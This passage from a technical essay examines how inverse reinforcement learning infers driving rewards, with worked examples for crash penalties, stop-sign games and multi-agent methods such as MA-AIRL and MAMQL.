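On the Las Vegas Strip, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles without the filter. A safety driver took over twice because of undesired behaviour. The test rules required the other takeovers, such as those at construction zones and bus stops. With the filter, the car drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and all the takeovers were mandatory. It coped with cars cutting in, sudden braking ahead and crowding outside the hotels. The demonstration is impressive, but about 16 miles of autonomous driving is too little to tell us much about crash rates.

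Phan-Minh and colleagues wanted the network to concentrate on "hard-to-specify nuances in behavior (e.g., speed profiles, clearances)" and left obvious danger to the filter. This division fits the view that margins are harder to define than contact. It fits less well with the idea that arriving is the easy part to specify, because the hard-to-specify behaviors include speed profiles as well as clearances. The engineers preferred to learn from people when to accelerate and how gently to stop, even though these choices concern the car's own progress.

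The filter also affected what the network learned, because the training target was the trajectory closest to the human's among those that passed the filter. When Phan-Minh and colleagues allowed possibly unsafe trajectories as targets, the collision rate rose to 0.036. Some of the caution the network learned therefore came from the handwritten rule rather than the demonstrations.

### Why recordings cannot set the size of a crash penalty

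DriveIRL has no feature for a crash as such. Other researchers have included one, and ran into a problem that follows directly from how maximum-entropy IRL adjusts its weights. Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fitted a separate reward to each of 100 drivers recorded on US Highway 101. For each driver they used 35 five-second recordings, and they compared each recording with around 30 candidate drives that varied in final speed and lane. The program moves each weight in the direction

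sum over recordings of (recorded feature − feature the model expects) − 2λ × weight

The first part is the rule from Ziebart and colleagues. The second part is a regularizer, which pulls every weight towards zero so that the model doesn't fit chance patterns in a small sample. The researchers choose its strength, λ.

Suppose the feature is 1 if the drive ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. Nobody in the recordings crashes, so the recorded feature is always 0. If some of the candidates do crash, the model assigns them a nonzero probability, and the expected feature is therefore above 0. The first part of the formula is then always negative. This keeps lowering the weight, which increases the crash penalty, until the regularizer balances the first part or the researchers stop the program.

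Consider a toy case with 35 recordings, in which each driver could choose between two drives that are identical except that one ends in a crash. Huang, Wu and Lv tried λ at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and in this case the crash penalty would settle at 3.8, 5.7 and 7.7. With λ at 0.01 and 350 recordings, it would settle at 7.7. The penalty changes with the researchers' settings and the amount of data, even though the driver's attitude to crashes stays the same.

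If none of the candidates crash, as in the work of Wu and colleagues, the feature is 0 in both the recordings and the model. The first part of the formula is then 0, and the weight keeps its initial value unless a regularizer shrinks it to zero.

Huang, Wu and Lv did include crashes among their candidates. They set the collision weight to −10 by hand because this predicted the drivers' behavior better than a learned weight did. A weight of −10 makes the worst collision in their data about 22,000 times less likely than an otherwise identical drive without one. This effectively rules out collisions, which works well for predicting drivers who never crash in the recordings, but it doesn't estimate how much those drivers would give up to avoid crashing.

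Speed is different because drivers don't always choose the same extreme. If a driver could do either 25 or 30 m/s in each of 100 recordings, with all else equal, and picked the higher speed 70 times, the weight on speed would be 0.17 per m/s. With 1,000 recordings and 700 fast choices, it would still be 0.17, because the driver's choices determine the weight and the regularizer hardly affects it.

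The trouble comes from any event that always happens or never happens in the data, so it can affect arrival as well as collision avoidance. If the driver had picked the higher speed all 100 times, the speed weight would have grown without limit too. So would a weight on reaching the destination, since recorded trips normally get there. Researchers rarely meet this problem with arrival because they usually measure it by speed, which varies from moment to moment.

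### Learning from distances instead of crashes

Avoidance can also be measured by something that varies, such as the gap a driver keeps, so that a program can learn from the differences. Huang, Wu and Lv included the time headway, which is the number of seconds the car would need to reach the current position of the vehicle in front. Their feature is exp(−headway), which is 0.37 at one second, 0.14 at two seconds and close to zero at longer headways. They included a similar feature for the car behind, and another for how much the driver makes others brake.

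The learned rewards predicted real driving reasonably well. In recordings not used for training, the best of the model's three most likely trajectories was on average 2.1 metres from the driver's actual position after five seconds, compared with 2.7 metres for a single reward shared by all drivers and 4.5 metres for a pair of standard formulas for following cars and changing lanes. Most drivers put a high weight on keeping clear of the cars in front and behind, but they differed in how much they cared about speed and comfort. On the highway, then, the wish to keep a distance from other cars looked at least as consistent across drivers as the wish to hurry, which counts against a general claim that collision avoidance is harder to learn.

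But the learned headway weight doesn't supply the missing penalty for a crash. Under exp(−headway), reducing headway from one second to none adds 2.7 times as much penalty as reducing it from two seconds to one. That ratio comes from the exponential function and would be the same for every driver. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses exp(−headway²) instead, which makes the ratio 1.8. Recordings can help to choose between such curves in the range where people drive, but nobody drives at a headway of zero, so the curve's value there is a guess.

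Headway features, unlike a car's own speed, also depend on predictions about other drivers. Huang, Wu and Lv first calculated the features using the recorded movements of the surrounding cars, with a formula for how they would react if the driver did something else. When they had to forecast those movements, as a real car must, the error of the individual rewards rose from 2.1 to 2.3 metres. They attribute this to poor estimates of the headway features, which had high weights for most drivers. They also tried keeping the surrounding cars on their recorded paths whatever the driver did. The shared reward then fitted the training data slightly better, but its error on new recordings rose from 2.7 to 3.2 metres. If the other cars can't react, some drives seem certain to end in a crash when in reality another driver would have braked.

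A feature could also measure the probability of a crash rather than whether one happens. Drivers accept small risks all the time and decline slightly larger ones, so this feature would vary in every recording, and its weight would show how much the driver cares about avoiding a crash relative to other goals. Huang, Liu and colleagues took a first step toward this with recordings of urban driving from Waymo's cars. A neural network predicts three possible futures for the surrounding traffic. Their safety feature counts overlaps between vehicles in each future, weighted by that future's probability, and the program learns how much weight to give the feature as a whole.

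Three predicted futures are far too few to represent a risk of one in a million, the kind of risk that careful drivers weigh. The prediction network can also wrongly predict an overlap on a path that the human drove safely. The human then appears to have accepted a crash, so the learned penalty shrinks and partly reflects the network's mistakes. The training schedule also limited how far the weights could move. Over 500 steps of shrinking size, any weight could change by only about 3.3 in total, whatever the data. The learned weights still predicted human choices better than hand-tuned ones, because a penalty only has to be large enough to rule out the candidates that crash.

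### Tests in place of demonstrations

Engineers can specify that a crash must not happen even if no driver will demonstrate one. Carmakers already test driving programs on sets of traffic scenarios with pass marks, such as a minimum gap or a maximum acceleration. In *Test-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Scenario-Based Testing*, Fischer, Werling and colleagues use the results of such tests to find the weights. Their program tries a set of weights, drives every scenario with them, and records how far each result is above or below the pass mark. It then changes the weights at random, mostly keeping changes that improve the results, and gives more importance to tests that are still failing.

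The work began with only two tests. In one, the car starts much too close to the car in front and must be within five metres of a safe distance four seconds into an eight-second drive. In the other, it starts well back and below its desired speed, and must finish within 1 m/s of that speed. A reward that favoured hard braking would pass the first test but fail the second, so the weights have to balance keeping a safe distance against reaching the desired speed. The program found weights that passed both tests and also improved the car's behaviour in a third situation.

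For a larger experiment, Fischer and colleagues simulated a driver whose reward they knew and turned that driver's final distances and speeds into tests. The learned weights passed every test, including those for 20 scenarios that the program hadn't trained on. The initial weights had passed 55 per cent of the tests for those 20 scenarios. The ratio of the learned gap weight to the learned speed weight was 0.0022, close to the simulated driver's 0.0025. But the weight on jerk, relative to the weight on speed, was about 40 times too large. No test measured jerk, so the tests did little to constrain that weight.

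They then wrote six tests based on three real drives in a Chinese merging area. The resulting weights passed 24 of 30 similar tests from other drives. Fischer and colleagues doubt that any single set of weights could pass them all, because the drivers had different styles. All these experiments involved following one car, whose movements were fixed in advance.

This is a good answer to the practical problem, and it may suit carmakers better than collecting demonstrations of near misses. But it doesn't recover the missing information about drivers, because an engineer chooses both the five-metre tolerance and the situations to test. Tests can show that a penalty is too small, but they can't show what it should be. Once a test passes comfortably, a wider margin adds almost nothing, so a penalty of 50 and a penalty of 5,000 can be equally good.

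### Bans instead of penalties

Since drivers never crash in the recordings, it may seem more natural to infer that crashing is forbidden than to estimate how much weight drivers give to avoiding it. A program can infer such constraints alongside the weights or instead of them. Fischer and colleagues note that their method can adjust constraints as well as weights, and they cite several other methods that account for constraints when inferring a cost function.

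Without a regularizer, the runaway crash penalty in the maximum-entropy model would become a ban on crashing. Removing the candidate drives that crash makes the recorded drives more probable, because the probability is redistributed among the remaining candidates. The same is true of removing anything else that nobody happened to do. If no one in a small set of recordings overtakes a lorry, forbidding that also makes the recordings more probable. A person therefore has to specify which of the missing behaviours should be forbidden.

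Setting a minimum gap has the same problem. If the program takes the smallest gap in the data as the limit, 35 recordings might give one second and 3,500 might give half a second, because the larger set is more likely to include a reckless or distracted driver. The program could ignore the most extreme drivers, but then a researcher has to decide how many to ignore.

A ban on crashes also needs a numerical threshold before a car can apply it, because every drive in traffic carries some risk and a car that had to avoid all risk could never drive. DriveIRL's filter assumes that nobody brakes harder than 3.5 m/s², which means accepting the risk that somebody will. Motional's engineers chose that figure, but anyone can compare it with how hard cars actually brake.

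## Two cars at a stop sign: what a yield reveals about each driver's reward

Unlike the single-driver methods, a game treats the other driver as making a choice too. The smallest version of the stop-sign game has two cars, and each can Go or Yield. R1(Go, Yield) is car 1's reward when car 1 goes and car 2 yields; car 1's action is always listed first. Suppose an observer watches the same two cars meet many times, and car 1 goes and car 2 yields every time.

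If the drivers are in a Nash equilibrium, the observer can conclude two things:

R1(Go, Yield) ≥ R1(Yield, Yield)

R2(Go, Yield) ≥ R2(Go, Go)

When car 2 waits, car 1's driver likes going at least as much as waiting. When car 1 goes, car 2's driver likes waiting at least as much as crashing. Each driver has four rewards, one for each combination of actions, and these two conditions involve only four of the eight. Neither condition includes car 1's reward for a crash, R1(Go, Go), so the recordings would look the same whether car 1's driver dreads a crash or enjoys it. Car 2's reward for a crash has an upper limit but no lower one, so a crash could be slightly worse than waiting or far worse.

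The conditions also leave out what car 2 would gain by going first, because car 1 never let it. The observer therefore learns no more about car 2's wish to arrive than about car 1's wish not to crash, which counts against the idea that only collision avoidance is hard to infer. But recordings of car 2 at an empty intersection could supply the missing information about its wish to arrive, and not about car 1's wish to avoid a crash.

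### Rewards that change the game

Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the full set of rewards that are compatible with an observed equilibrium. They prove that in a game with any number of players and time steps, a behaviour π is a Nash equilibrium exactly when, for every player i and every alternative action,

(π − π̃)(I − γPπ)⁻¹Rᵢ ≥ 0

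Here π̃ is the same behaviour except that player i takes the alternative action, P holds the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and I is the identity matrix. The inverse matrix adds up discounted future rewards, assuming everyone behaves as observed from then on. A single decision has no future rewards to count, so γ is 0 and the formula reduces to the two stop-sign conditions. However long the game is, the formula gives zero weight to player i's rewards for cases in which the others depart from their observed behaviour.

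An early draft of the paper illustrates the result with a stag hunt. Two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can only catch together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. Normally it is an equilibrium for both to hunt the stag and also for both to hunt hares. The observer only ever sees them hunt the stag. Freihaut and Ramponi give two examples of compatible rewards:

| Outcome | First reward | Second reward |
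|---|---|---|
| Both hunt the stag | 2 each | 2 each |
| One hunts the stag, the other a hare | 0 each | −1 for the stag hunter, 2 for the hare hunter |
| Both hunt hares | −1 each | −10 each |

Under the first reward, the stag is the better choice whatever the other hunter does, so both hunting hares is no longer an equilibrium. Under the second, it becomes an equilibrium for one to hunt the stag and the other a hare, so the hunters do well by choosing differently, as cars do at a stop sign. The observer never saw the outcome that receives the −10.

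The second example depends on a tie, because a hunter who switches to hares while the other hunts the stag still gets exactly 2. If the observed choices must be strictly better than the alternatives, a compatible reward in a two-by-two game can add or remove only one pure equilibrium (one without randomness), the one in which both players do the opposite of what the observer saw. At the stop sign, that is the equilibrium in which car 2 goes first. If an analyst infers that car 1 enjoys crashing, this equilibrium disappears and the modelled car 1 never yields. An analyst can also add an equilibrium that does not exist. Suppose that car 2's driver is a nervous beginner who would rather wait even when car 1 waits, but the analyst assumes the beginner has an ordinary wish to go first. A car that relied on this model might stop and wait for the beginner, who would also wait.

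Skalse and Abate showed that when a program learns a single driver's reward, ambiguity in that reward does no harm while it is used in the environment it was learned from, because all the best policies have the same value. In a game, different equilibria can have different values for the same player. Freihaut and Ramponi prove that there are games in which a program can learn a reward that fits the observed equilibrium perfectly, find an equilibrium of that reward, and still leave a player able to improve by an amount of order 1/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.9, that is about ten times the largest reward for a single step, which is as large as the whole return can be. The proof constructs one such game and does not establish how common they are. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues had already observed, in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that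 rewards learned naively in games tend to lack useful structure.

Freihaut and Ramponi's first suggestion is to accept only rewards that are compatible with every equilibrium of the true game. At the stop sign, an observer who also saw car 2 go first would learn that car 1 prefers waiting to crashing and that car 2 prefers going to waiting. The inferred game would then have the right pure equilibria, though the size of the crash penalty would still be unknown. Such observations are available in traffic, because the same driver sometimes arrives on the right and sometimes on the left, but the analyst must assume that the driver's reward is the same on both sides.

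### A driver who is not perfectly consistent

Real drivers sometimes hesitate when they could go, which causes trouble for a model that assumes an exact equilibrium. If car 1 yields even once in a million encounters, an exact equilibrium requires going and yielding to be equally good for it, so R1(Go, Yield) must equal R1(Yield, Yield). If car 1 never yields, R1(Go, Yield) can be higher by any amount. The two cases lead to very different sets of rewards, yet it would take millions of encounters to tell them apart.

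*Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) uses an example of this kind to prove that no fixed number of observations is enough in general. The problem becomes solvable if players may fall short of their best response by a small amount α. The data needed then grow in proportion to 1/(ε²α), where ε is the error the analyst will accept in the rewards.

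A noisily rational driver avoids the sharp jump between "never" and "rarely". Let car 1 receive 1 for going when the other car yields, 0 for waiting and −10 for a crash, and suppose that car 2 goes 1 per cent of the time. Going is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89 on average, and waiting is worth 0. With β = 1,

chance of going = exp(0.89) / (exp(0.89) + exp(0)) ≈ 0.71

Doubling the crash penalty to 20 lowers the chance of going only to 0.69, while doubling the value of going to 2 raises it to 0.87. An observer would therefore need about 55 encounters to detect the doubled value of going and about 3,700 to detect the doubled crash penalty. These figures assume the usual statistical standards of a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real difference. Around 26 of the 3,700 encounters would end in a crash. If car 2 went only 0.1 per cent of the time,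 detecting the doubled penalty would take about 400,000 encounters.

These figures assume that the observer already knows every other reward. Otherwise, no amount of data is enough. If a is car 1's advantage from going rather than waiting when car 2 yields, and b is the same advantage when car 2 goes, then car 1's behaviour depends only on the weighted average 0.99a + 0.01b. The true values, a = 1 and b = −10, give 0.89. So do a = 0.9 and b = −0.1, where a crash hardly matters, and a = 0.8 and b = 9.8, where the driver likes crashing. An analyst who uses a regularizer that penalizes large values will get about a = 0.90 and b = 0.01, which amounts to no crash penalty.

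An analyst can estimate a from crossings of an empty intersection, then calculate b from the average. But any error in a produces an error 99 times as large in b. For example, estimating a at 1.05 instead of 1 leads to an inferred crash penalty of about 15 instead of 10.

Freihaut and Ramponi reach the same conclusion for games in general, where the data identify only a player's average reward given how the others behave. They find an exception when each player's reward is the sum of a part that depends on their own action and a part that depends on the other player's. The full reward can then be identifiable up to a constant. A reward for arriving can have this form, but a crash penalty cannot, because it applies only when both cars go. Under such a sum, going would be worth the same extra amount whatever the other car did. This supports treating collision avoidance as the harder part more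 strongly than anything in the Nash conditions does.

Other work on games also doesn't claim to find the one true reward. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) returns a set of plausible rewards when the data don't identify a single one, while *MA-UITD* (2026) picks a representative reward for each agent. When the noise level is also unknown, *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) estimates it together with the rewards, but it has to fix the overall size of the reward weights first, because doubling both the rewards and the noise leaves behaviour unchanged.

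### Does noise leave only one equilibrium?

Freihaut and Ramponi's main remedy is entropy regularization, which gives each player a bonus for being unpredictable. A player's best response is then the noisily rational choice described above. When all players respond to one another this way, they are in a quantal response equilibrium. Freihaut and Ramponi treat this equilibrium as unique, so they don't need to determine which equilibrium the players chose. In their experiments on simple games, rewards inferred from noisy play created no new pure equilibria and correlated much better with the true rewards than those inferred from Nash play.

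In their draft, Freihaut and Ramponi work through a stag hunt that pays each hunter 3 if both hunt the stag, 1 if both hunt hares and 0 if they split up. The noisier hunter chooses the stag 78 per cent of the time and the other 89 per cent. From these frequencies and the known noise levels, Freihaut and Ramponi correctly infer that the stag is better by about 3 when the other hunter chooses it and worse by about 1 when the other hunts hares. This rules out the two strange rewards described earlier. However, small changes in the frequencies can change the result a lot. If the first frequency were 80 per cent instead of 78, the same equations would give about 3.6 and 4.0 instead of 3 and 1. The method also needs hunters with identical rewards but different noise levels. With equal noise, they would choose the stag equally often, and the two equations would be the same.

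The claim that the equilibrium is unique does not hold for every game. In *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, Kianercy and Galstyan (2011) analysed pairs of players who learn while choosing noisily. They found that games with several Nash equilibria have three noisy equilibria when the noise is low and only one when it exceeds a critical level. Their examples include a stag hunt and the hawk-dove game, which has the same structure as the stop sign. According to *Singularities and Catastrophes in Economics* (2019), McKelvey and co-authors had earlier analysed how the noisy equilibria split in the closely related game of chicken. Freihaut and Ramponi cite a paper by Leonardos and colleagues as support for uniqueness, but that paper is about competition between agents, and two drivers at a stop sign mainly need to coordinate.

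Kianercy and Galstyan's equations can be used to find the equilibria of the stop-sign game. If both drivers have car 1's rewards and a noise level (1/β) of 1, there are three equilibria. In the first, car 1 goes 73 per cent of the time and car 2 about 0.09 per cent. The second is the reverse, and in the third each car goes 21 per cent of the time. There is a single equilibrium only when the noise exceeds about 2.2. Each driver then goes at least 28 per cent of the time, so they crash in about 8 per cent of encounters or more. Raising the crash penalty to 100 reduces this only to about 5 per cent. *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024) confirms that enough noise produces a unique equilibrium in any finite game, but the noise required here is too high to describe real drivers.

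An observer can use the noisy-choice formula even when there are several equilibria, because it holds at each of them. But the inferred rewards don't determine which car goes first, so they aren't enough to predict what the drivers will do. The drivers are identical even in the two lopsided equilibria, so an observer who sees car 1 go often and car 2 hardly ever would be wrong to conclude that car 1's driver is bolder.

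### Preference or convention

A driver may yield because of a preference, perhaps because they care about the other person's time or are especially afraid of crashes. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis study a similar problem, trying to separate people's altruism from what they want for themselves. Drivers may also yield because of a convention, such as California's rule that the car on the right goes first in a tie. The rule then selects an equilibrium without changing anyone's reward.

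The convention explanation requires much weaker assumptions about the driver. With the rewards above, a completely selfish driver yields whenever the chance that the other car will go is more than 1 in 11, and a right-of-way rule easily makes the driver that confident. Now suppose the other car is sure to wait. Going gives the driver 1 and the other person 0, while yielding does the reverse. Altruism explains a yield here only if the driver values the other person's reward more than their own. Some drivers do wave others through, but altruism seems a poor explanation of routine yielding at stop signs.

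An analyst who ignores conventions can mistake a driver's expectations for preferences. Suppose that car 1's driver has the usual crash penalty of 10 but expects car 2 to go 2 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 1 per cent. An analyst who uses the true figure will infer a penalty of 21. Assumptions about how the drivers interact also affect the inferred reward. *Diversity in Action* (Muench, Oliehoek and Gavrila, 2020) notes that traffic models commonly treat the other road user as a moving obstacle or assume that a single "brain" controls everyone and maximizes a shared reward. In the paper's simulations, dropping the assumption that road users instantly communicate their actions to one another led to significantly different inferred rewards.

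Observing drivers on both sides of the junction helps show whether they yield out of consideration or because of the priority rule. An unusually considerate driver should yield more than others on either side. If drivers yield when they are on the left and go when they are on the right, the rule explains their behaviour better than their character does. But a driver might also dislike breaking rules, which would make the convention part of their reward. An observer could check for this in encounters where the car with priority fails to move. A driver who follows the rule only to avoid a crash will go once the other car is clearly waiting, while one who values the rule itself will hold back for longer. Real behaviour at stop signs, which a later section covers, is rarely this clear.

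### A partner who does not yield

This ambiguity is harmless if a car only has to drive in the same traffic under the same convention. When car 1 always goes, yielding is at least as good as crashing for car 2 under every compatible reward. If the preference is strict, a program using any of these rewards could replace car 2's driver without changing how car 2 behaves. The same is true of noisy drivers as long as the other car goes as often as before.

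The choice of reward matters when the other driver behaves differently from the one in the original recordings. The table shows how often a noisily rational car 1 would go under each of the three rewards that fit those recordings equally well.

| Advantage of going if the other yields / goes | Other goes 1% of the time | Other goes 10% | Other goes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / −10 (true) | 71% | 47% | 1% |
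| 0.9 / −0.1 | 71% | 69% | 60% |
| 0.8 / +9.8 | 71% | 85% | 99.5% |

Against a driver who goes half the time, a program with the true reward crashes in about 0.5 per cent of encounters, and one with the second reward crashes in about 30 per cent. Always picking the better action would not make the program with the second reward any safer, because it would pull out unless it thought the other car was more than 90 per cent likely to go. With the true reward, it would pull out only if it thought that chance was below 9 per cent.

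The middle column suggests that the three rewards would be easy to tell apart if the observer could watch the same driver face a partner who goes 10 per cent of the time. If the value of going were already known, about 36 encounters, instead of 3,700, would be enough to distinguish a crash penalty of 10 from one of 20.

In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) develop this idea for games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a noisily rational follower responds. They prove that in some games a leader who never varies its strategy cannot reliably learn a good enough reward for the follower, however many responses it observes. Their algorithm instead chooses the strategy that should reveal most about the follower's reward. After K observations, the leader's loss from using the learned reward shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, so halving the loss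 takes four times as much data. They prove that no method can improve on this rate in general. In a simulated game between rangers and poachers, the algorithm did about as well as or better than the alternatives, including some that had the advantage of observing play at a known equilibrium.

The guarantee requires a warm-up phase whose length grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. For the stop-sign game, with its crash penalty of 10, the exponential factor alone is around 500 million. Bergerault and colleagues note that the algorithm can run with a shorter warm-up in practice. Real encounters between cars unfold over several steps, and they have not yet extended the algorithm to games of that kind.

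On a real road, the method would also require a car to go sometimes when it ought to yield. In the example with a 10 per cent chance of going, nearly 5 per cent of encounters would end in a crash. Ordinary traffic provides some of this variation without experiments, because some drivers are pushier than others. But to learn from it, an analyst has to know how pushy each driver expected the other to be.

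## Four simulated cars at an intersection: learning a reward for each car

Haynam and colleagues tested their learning method on a larger game than the one in which two cars choose once between going and yielding. Four simulated cars meet at an intersection, and at each of many steps, each car slows down, holds its speed or speeds up. The rewards are again 2 for arriving and −4 for a collision, and discounting makes the cars compete for the right of way.

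The demonstrators were programs already trained to drive using this reward. Haynam and colleagues recorded their driving, ran the learning method on the recordings without giving it the reward, and compared the reward it inferred with the true one. This comparison is impossible for human drivers because their true rewards are unknown.

The official code, USC-Lira's *Multi-Agent Marginal Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, runs the intersection in highway-env, an open-source driving simulator. In Farama Foundation's *Rewards*, the simulator's developers explain that they keep rewards as simple as possible and don't reward a safe distance. They expect a car to learn to keep its distance anyway, because the car ahead could brake at any time. The four-car reward is equally sparse. If the demonstrators leave gaps or take turns, they do so to avoid the 4-point collision penalty, not because of a separate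 preference that a learner could find. The experiment therefore tests whether a program can recover a penalty for collisions, but not whether it can recover preferences about how much distance to keep or who goes first.

### One set of values for both the policy and the reward

The maximum-entropy method described earlier has to work out how a driver would behave every time it adjusts the weights. This is slow, and Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, found a way to avoid it for a single agent. Their program learns a value Q(s, a), which is the return a driver can expect after taking action a in state s, including a bonus for staying unpredictable later. A noisily rational driver then chooses with probability

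π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / exp(V(s)), where V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

The sum runs over all the driver's actions, and V(s) is the value of being in state s. The same numbers also give the reward. Q is the reward for the current step plus the discounted value of whatever comes next, so subtracting the second part leaves the first:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × expected V(next state)

The program therefore learns one function instead of searching for a reward and a policy in turn. When it has only recordings to learn from, it minimizes

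− average of [Q(s, a) − V(s)] + (1/4α) × average of [Q(s, a) − γV(next state)]²

The first bracket is the logarithm of the probability of the recorded action, so it makes the driver's actual choices likely. The second bracket is the implied reward. Squaring it penalizes large rewards, and the researcher sets the strength of the penalty with α.

Besides guarding against chance patterns, this penalty determines which rewards are learned when several fit the recordings equally well. Suppose that a driver makes a single choice at a stop sign and waits in 80 of 100 recordings. The value of waiting must exceed the value of going by log 4, or about 1.39, but any two numbers with that difference predict the same behaviour. A weak penalty leads to +0.28 for waiting and −1.11 for going because the penalty is smallest when the average reward over the recordings is zero, although nothing in the driver's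 behaviour implies that average.

Garg and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.99 between the learned and true rewards on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They also acknowledge that the learned rewards depend on the dynamics of the environment where the demonstrations took place, so a program can't simply reuse them elsewhere. For a car, those dynamics include how other drivers respond. That dependence removes much of the reason for inferring a reward, which was that it should transfer better than a copied policy.

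### An earlier method for several agents

Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already built MA-AIRL, a method for games. It trains two programs for every agent. One imitates the demonstrations, and the other, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the imitations from the originals. The discriminator's scores become the imitator's reward. The two programs train in turns, and if training succeeds, the discriminator will contain an estimate of what the demonstrator wanted.

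Yu and colleagues tested MA-AIRL on simulated particles that move towards landmarks, using 200 recorded episodes of 50 steps each. In a game where one agent tries to reach a target and another tries to keep it away, the learned rewards had an average correlation of 0.69 with the true ones. An earlier adversarial method designed only to imitate behaviour reached 0.45.

MA-AIRL uses an unusual definition of equilibrium. Agents take turns reconsidering their actions, each choosing with some randomness given what the others are doing at that moment, until the frequencies of the different combinations settle. At the two-car stop sign from the previous section, where a driver gets 1 for going alone, 0 for waiting and −10 for a crash, they always settle at the same values. Exactly one car goes in 84 per cent of encounters, both wait in nearly all the rest, and they crash about once in 50,000. If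 the drivers instead choose independently, each going 21 per cent of the time, they crash in about 4 per cent of encounters.

The assumption of Yu and colleagues removes the problem of several equilibria by supposing that drivers have already reacted to one another before they commit. That could be true of cars creeping forward in full view of each other, but the assumption can badly mislead an analyst if the drivers chose without seeing what the other would do. The driver from the previous section goes in 71 per cent of encounters, while the other car goes in 1 per cent. If the two choose independently, the first driver also goes 71 per cent of the time in the rare encounters where the other car goes. An analyst who assumes that the driver saw the other car going and pulled out anyway would conclude that this driver gains 0.89 from a crash.

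### Averaging over the other three cars

Haynam and colleagues instead assume that a car chooses its action without knowing the others' current actions, so it has to average over them. They call their method Multi-Agent Marginal Q-Learning from Demonstrations (MAMQL). In statistics, "marginal" describes a quantity averaged over all the other variables.

Car 1's full value function, Q₁(s, a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄), gives its expected return when all four cars take particular actions in state s. MAMQL replaces this with

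Q̄₁(s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) π₃(a₃ | s) π₄(a₄ | s) Q₁(s, a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄)

where the sum runs over everything the other three cars might do. The result is a value for each of car 1's own three actions, and car 1 chooses among them with the noisily rational rule:

π₁(a₁ | s) = exp(Q̄₁(s, a₁)) / Σ exp(Q̄₁(s, a))

Suppose speeding up is worth 1.8 to car 1 if the others hold back and −4 if one of them crosses its path, which happens 5 per cent of the time. The average value of speeding up is then 0.95 × 1.8 − 0.05 × 4 = 1.51. If holding speed is worth 1.5 and slowing down 1.2, car 1 speeds up 37 per cent of the time, holds its speed 36 per cent and slows down 27 per cent. If the chance of another car crossing its path rises to 50 per cent, car 1 speeds up only 4 per cent of the time.

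The first set of probabilities is close to random because the differences in value are small compared with a noise level of 1. As in the two-car game, the size of the learned rewards depends on the noise level the researcher assumes.

Once the other cars have been averaged out, car 1's problem has the same form as a single driver's, so MAMQL can train car 1's averaged values with the loss from IQ-Learn. It does the same for each of the other cars. Each car's average depends on the other cars' policies, which come from their own values, so all four have to improve together. *MA-UITD*, which compares several of these methods, reports that the published training procedure also runs the partly trained cars in the environment to collect more experience. MAMQL needs a fixed list of actions because the noisily rational rule sums the values of all of them.

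### Three equations for 81 rewards

Finally, MAMQL subtracts the discounted value of the next state from Q̄₁ to get an averaged reward for each of car 1's three actions. In a separate step, it fits a reward function whose average over the other cars' actions matches those three rewards.

With four cars and three actions each, there are 3⁴ = 81 combinations of actions in every state, and car 1's reward could differ in each of them. The recovery step gives only three equations per state, one for each action of car 1, which leaves 78 degrees of freedom. Each equation constrains only an average over 27 combinations. The driver's behaviour provides just two independent facts per state, because the probabilities of car 1's three actions add up to one. The third constraint comes from the penalty in the loss.

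Regularization selects one of the solutions and, as at the two-car stop sign, the result can have almost no crash penalty. If speeding up leads to a crash 5 per cent of the time, true rewards of −4 for a crash and 0 otherwise average −0.2. Among rewards with that average, minimizing the sum of squares gives −0.01 for a crash and −0.21 otherwise. Weighting the squares by how often each case occurs gives −0.2 for both.

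A reward that depends only on the state and car 1's own action has three unknowns per state. A comfort penalty for accelerating has this form, and so does a reward for arriving, at least when arrival depends only on the car's own movement. The three equations are then enough to determine the reward, once the penalty in the loss has fixed its overall level. Based on this count of unknowns, arrival is much easier to recover than collision avoidance, regardless of how clearly either can be defined. The theorem on compatible rewards in the previous section supports the same conclusion.

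Some recent work compensates for the shortage of equations by adding structure. *DIML* (2026) calls the inference of separate agents' rewards ill-posed without additional structure, and learns a shared rule that turns everyone's actions into payoffs. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* shows that rewards can be identified in two-player games if, among other assumptions, the rewards are linear and the players' interests are strictly opposed. That result doesn't cover drivers, because they share an interest in not crashing.

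### When the collision is visible in the state

The count above treats each of the 81 rewards as a separate unknown, which overstates the difficulty if the learner can see collisions. In a simulator, two cars that have hit each other are in a different state from two cars that have passed each other. *MA-UITD* uses this difference by attaching rewards only to the state that results from all the cars' actions. Such a reward can still express the value of any combination of actions if different actions lead to visibly different results.

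Suppose we also tell the learner that only arrivals and collisions matter. It then has two unknown numbers to find for the whole intersection, and every state contributes its own equations. The averaged reward is −0.2 where speeding up leads to a crash 5 per cent of the time, and −2 where it does so half the time. Dividing either reward by its crash probability gives −4 for a crash, so the driver's reluctance to enter either state is evidence about the same number.

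This is a serious objection to any claim that collision penalties are unrecoverable in principle, but it relies on a designer having already given the learner a feature for collisions. That feature is easy to supply because the simulator detects contact automatically. A feature for cutting in or taking another driver's turn would be much harder to supply, because people disagree about which events count. The learner also needs recordings of states in which a crash is a real possibility. MA-UITD warns in its discussion that rewards outside the observed states depend largely on regularization and on the kind of function the researcher fits.

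### How well the learned cars drove

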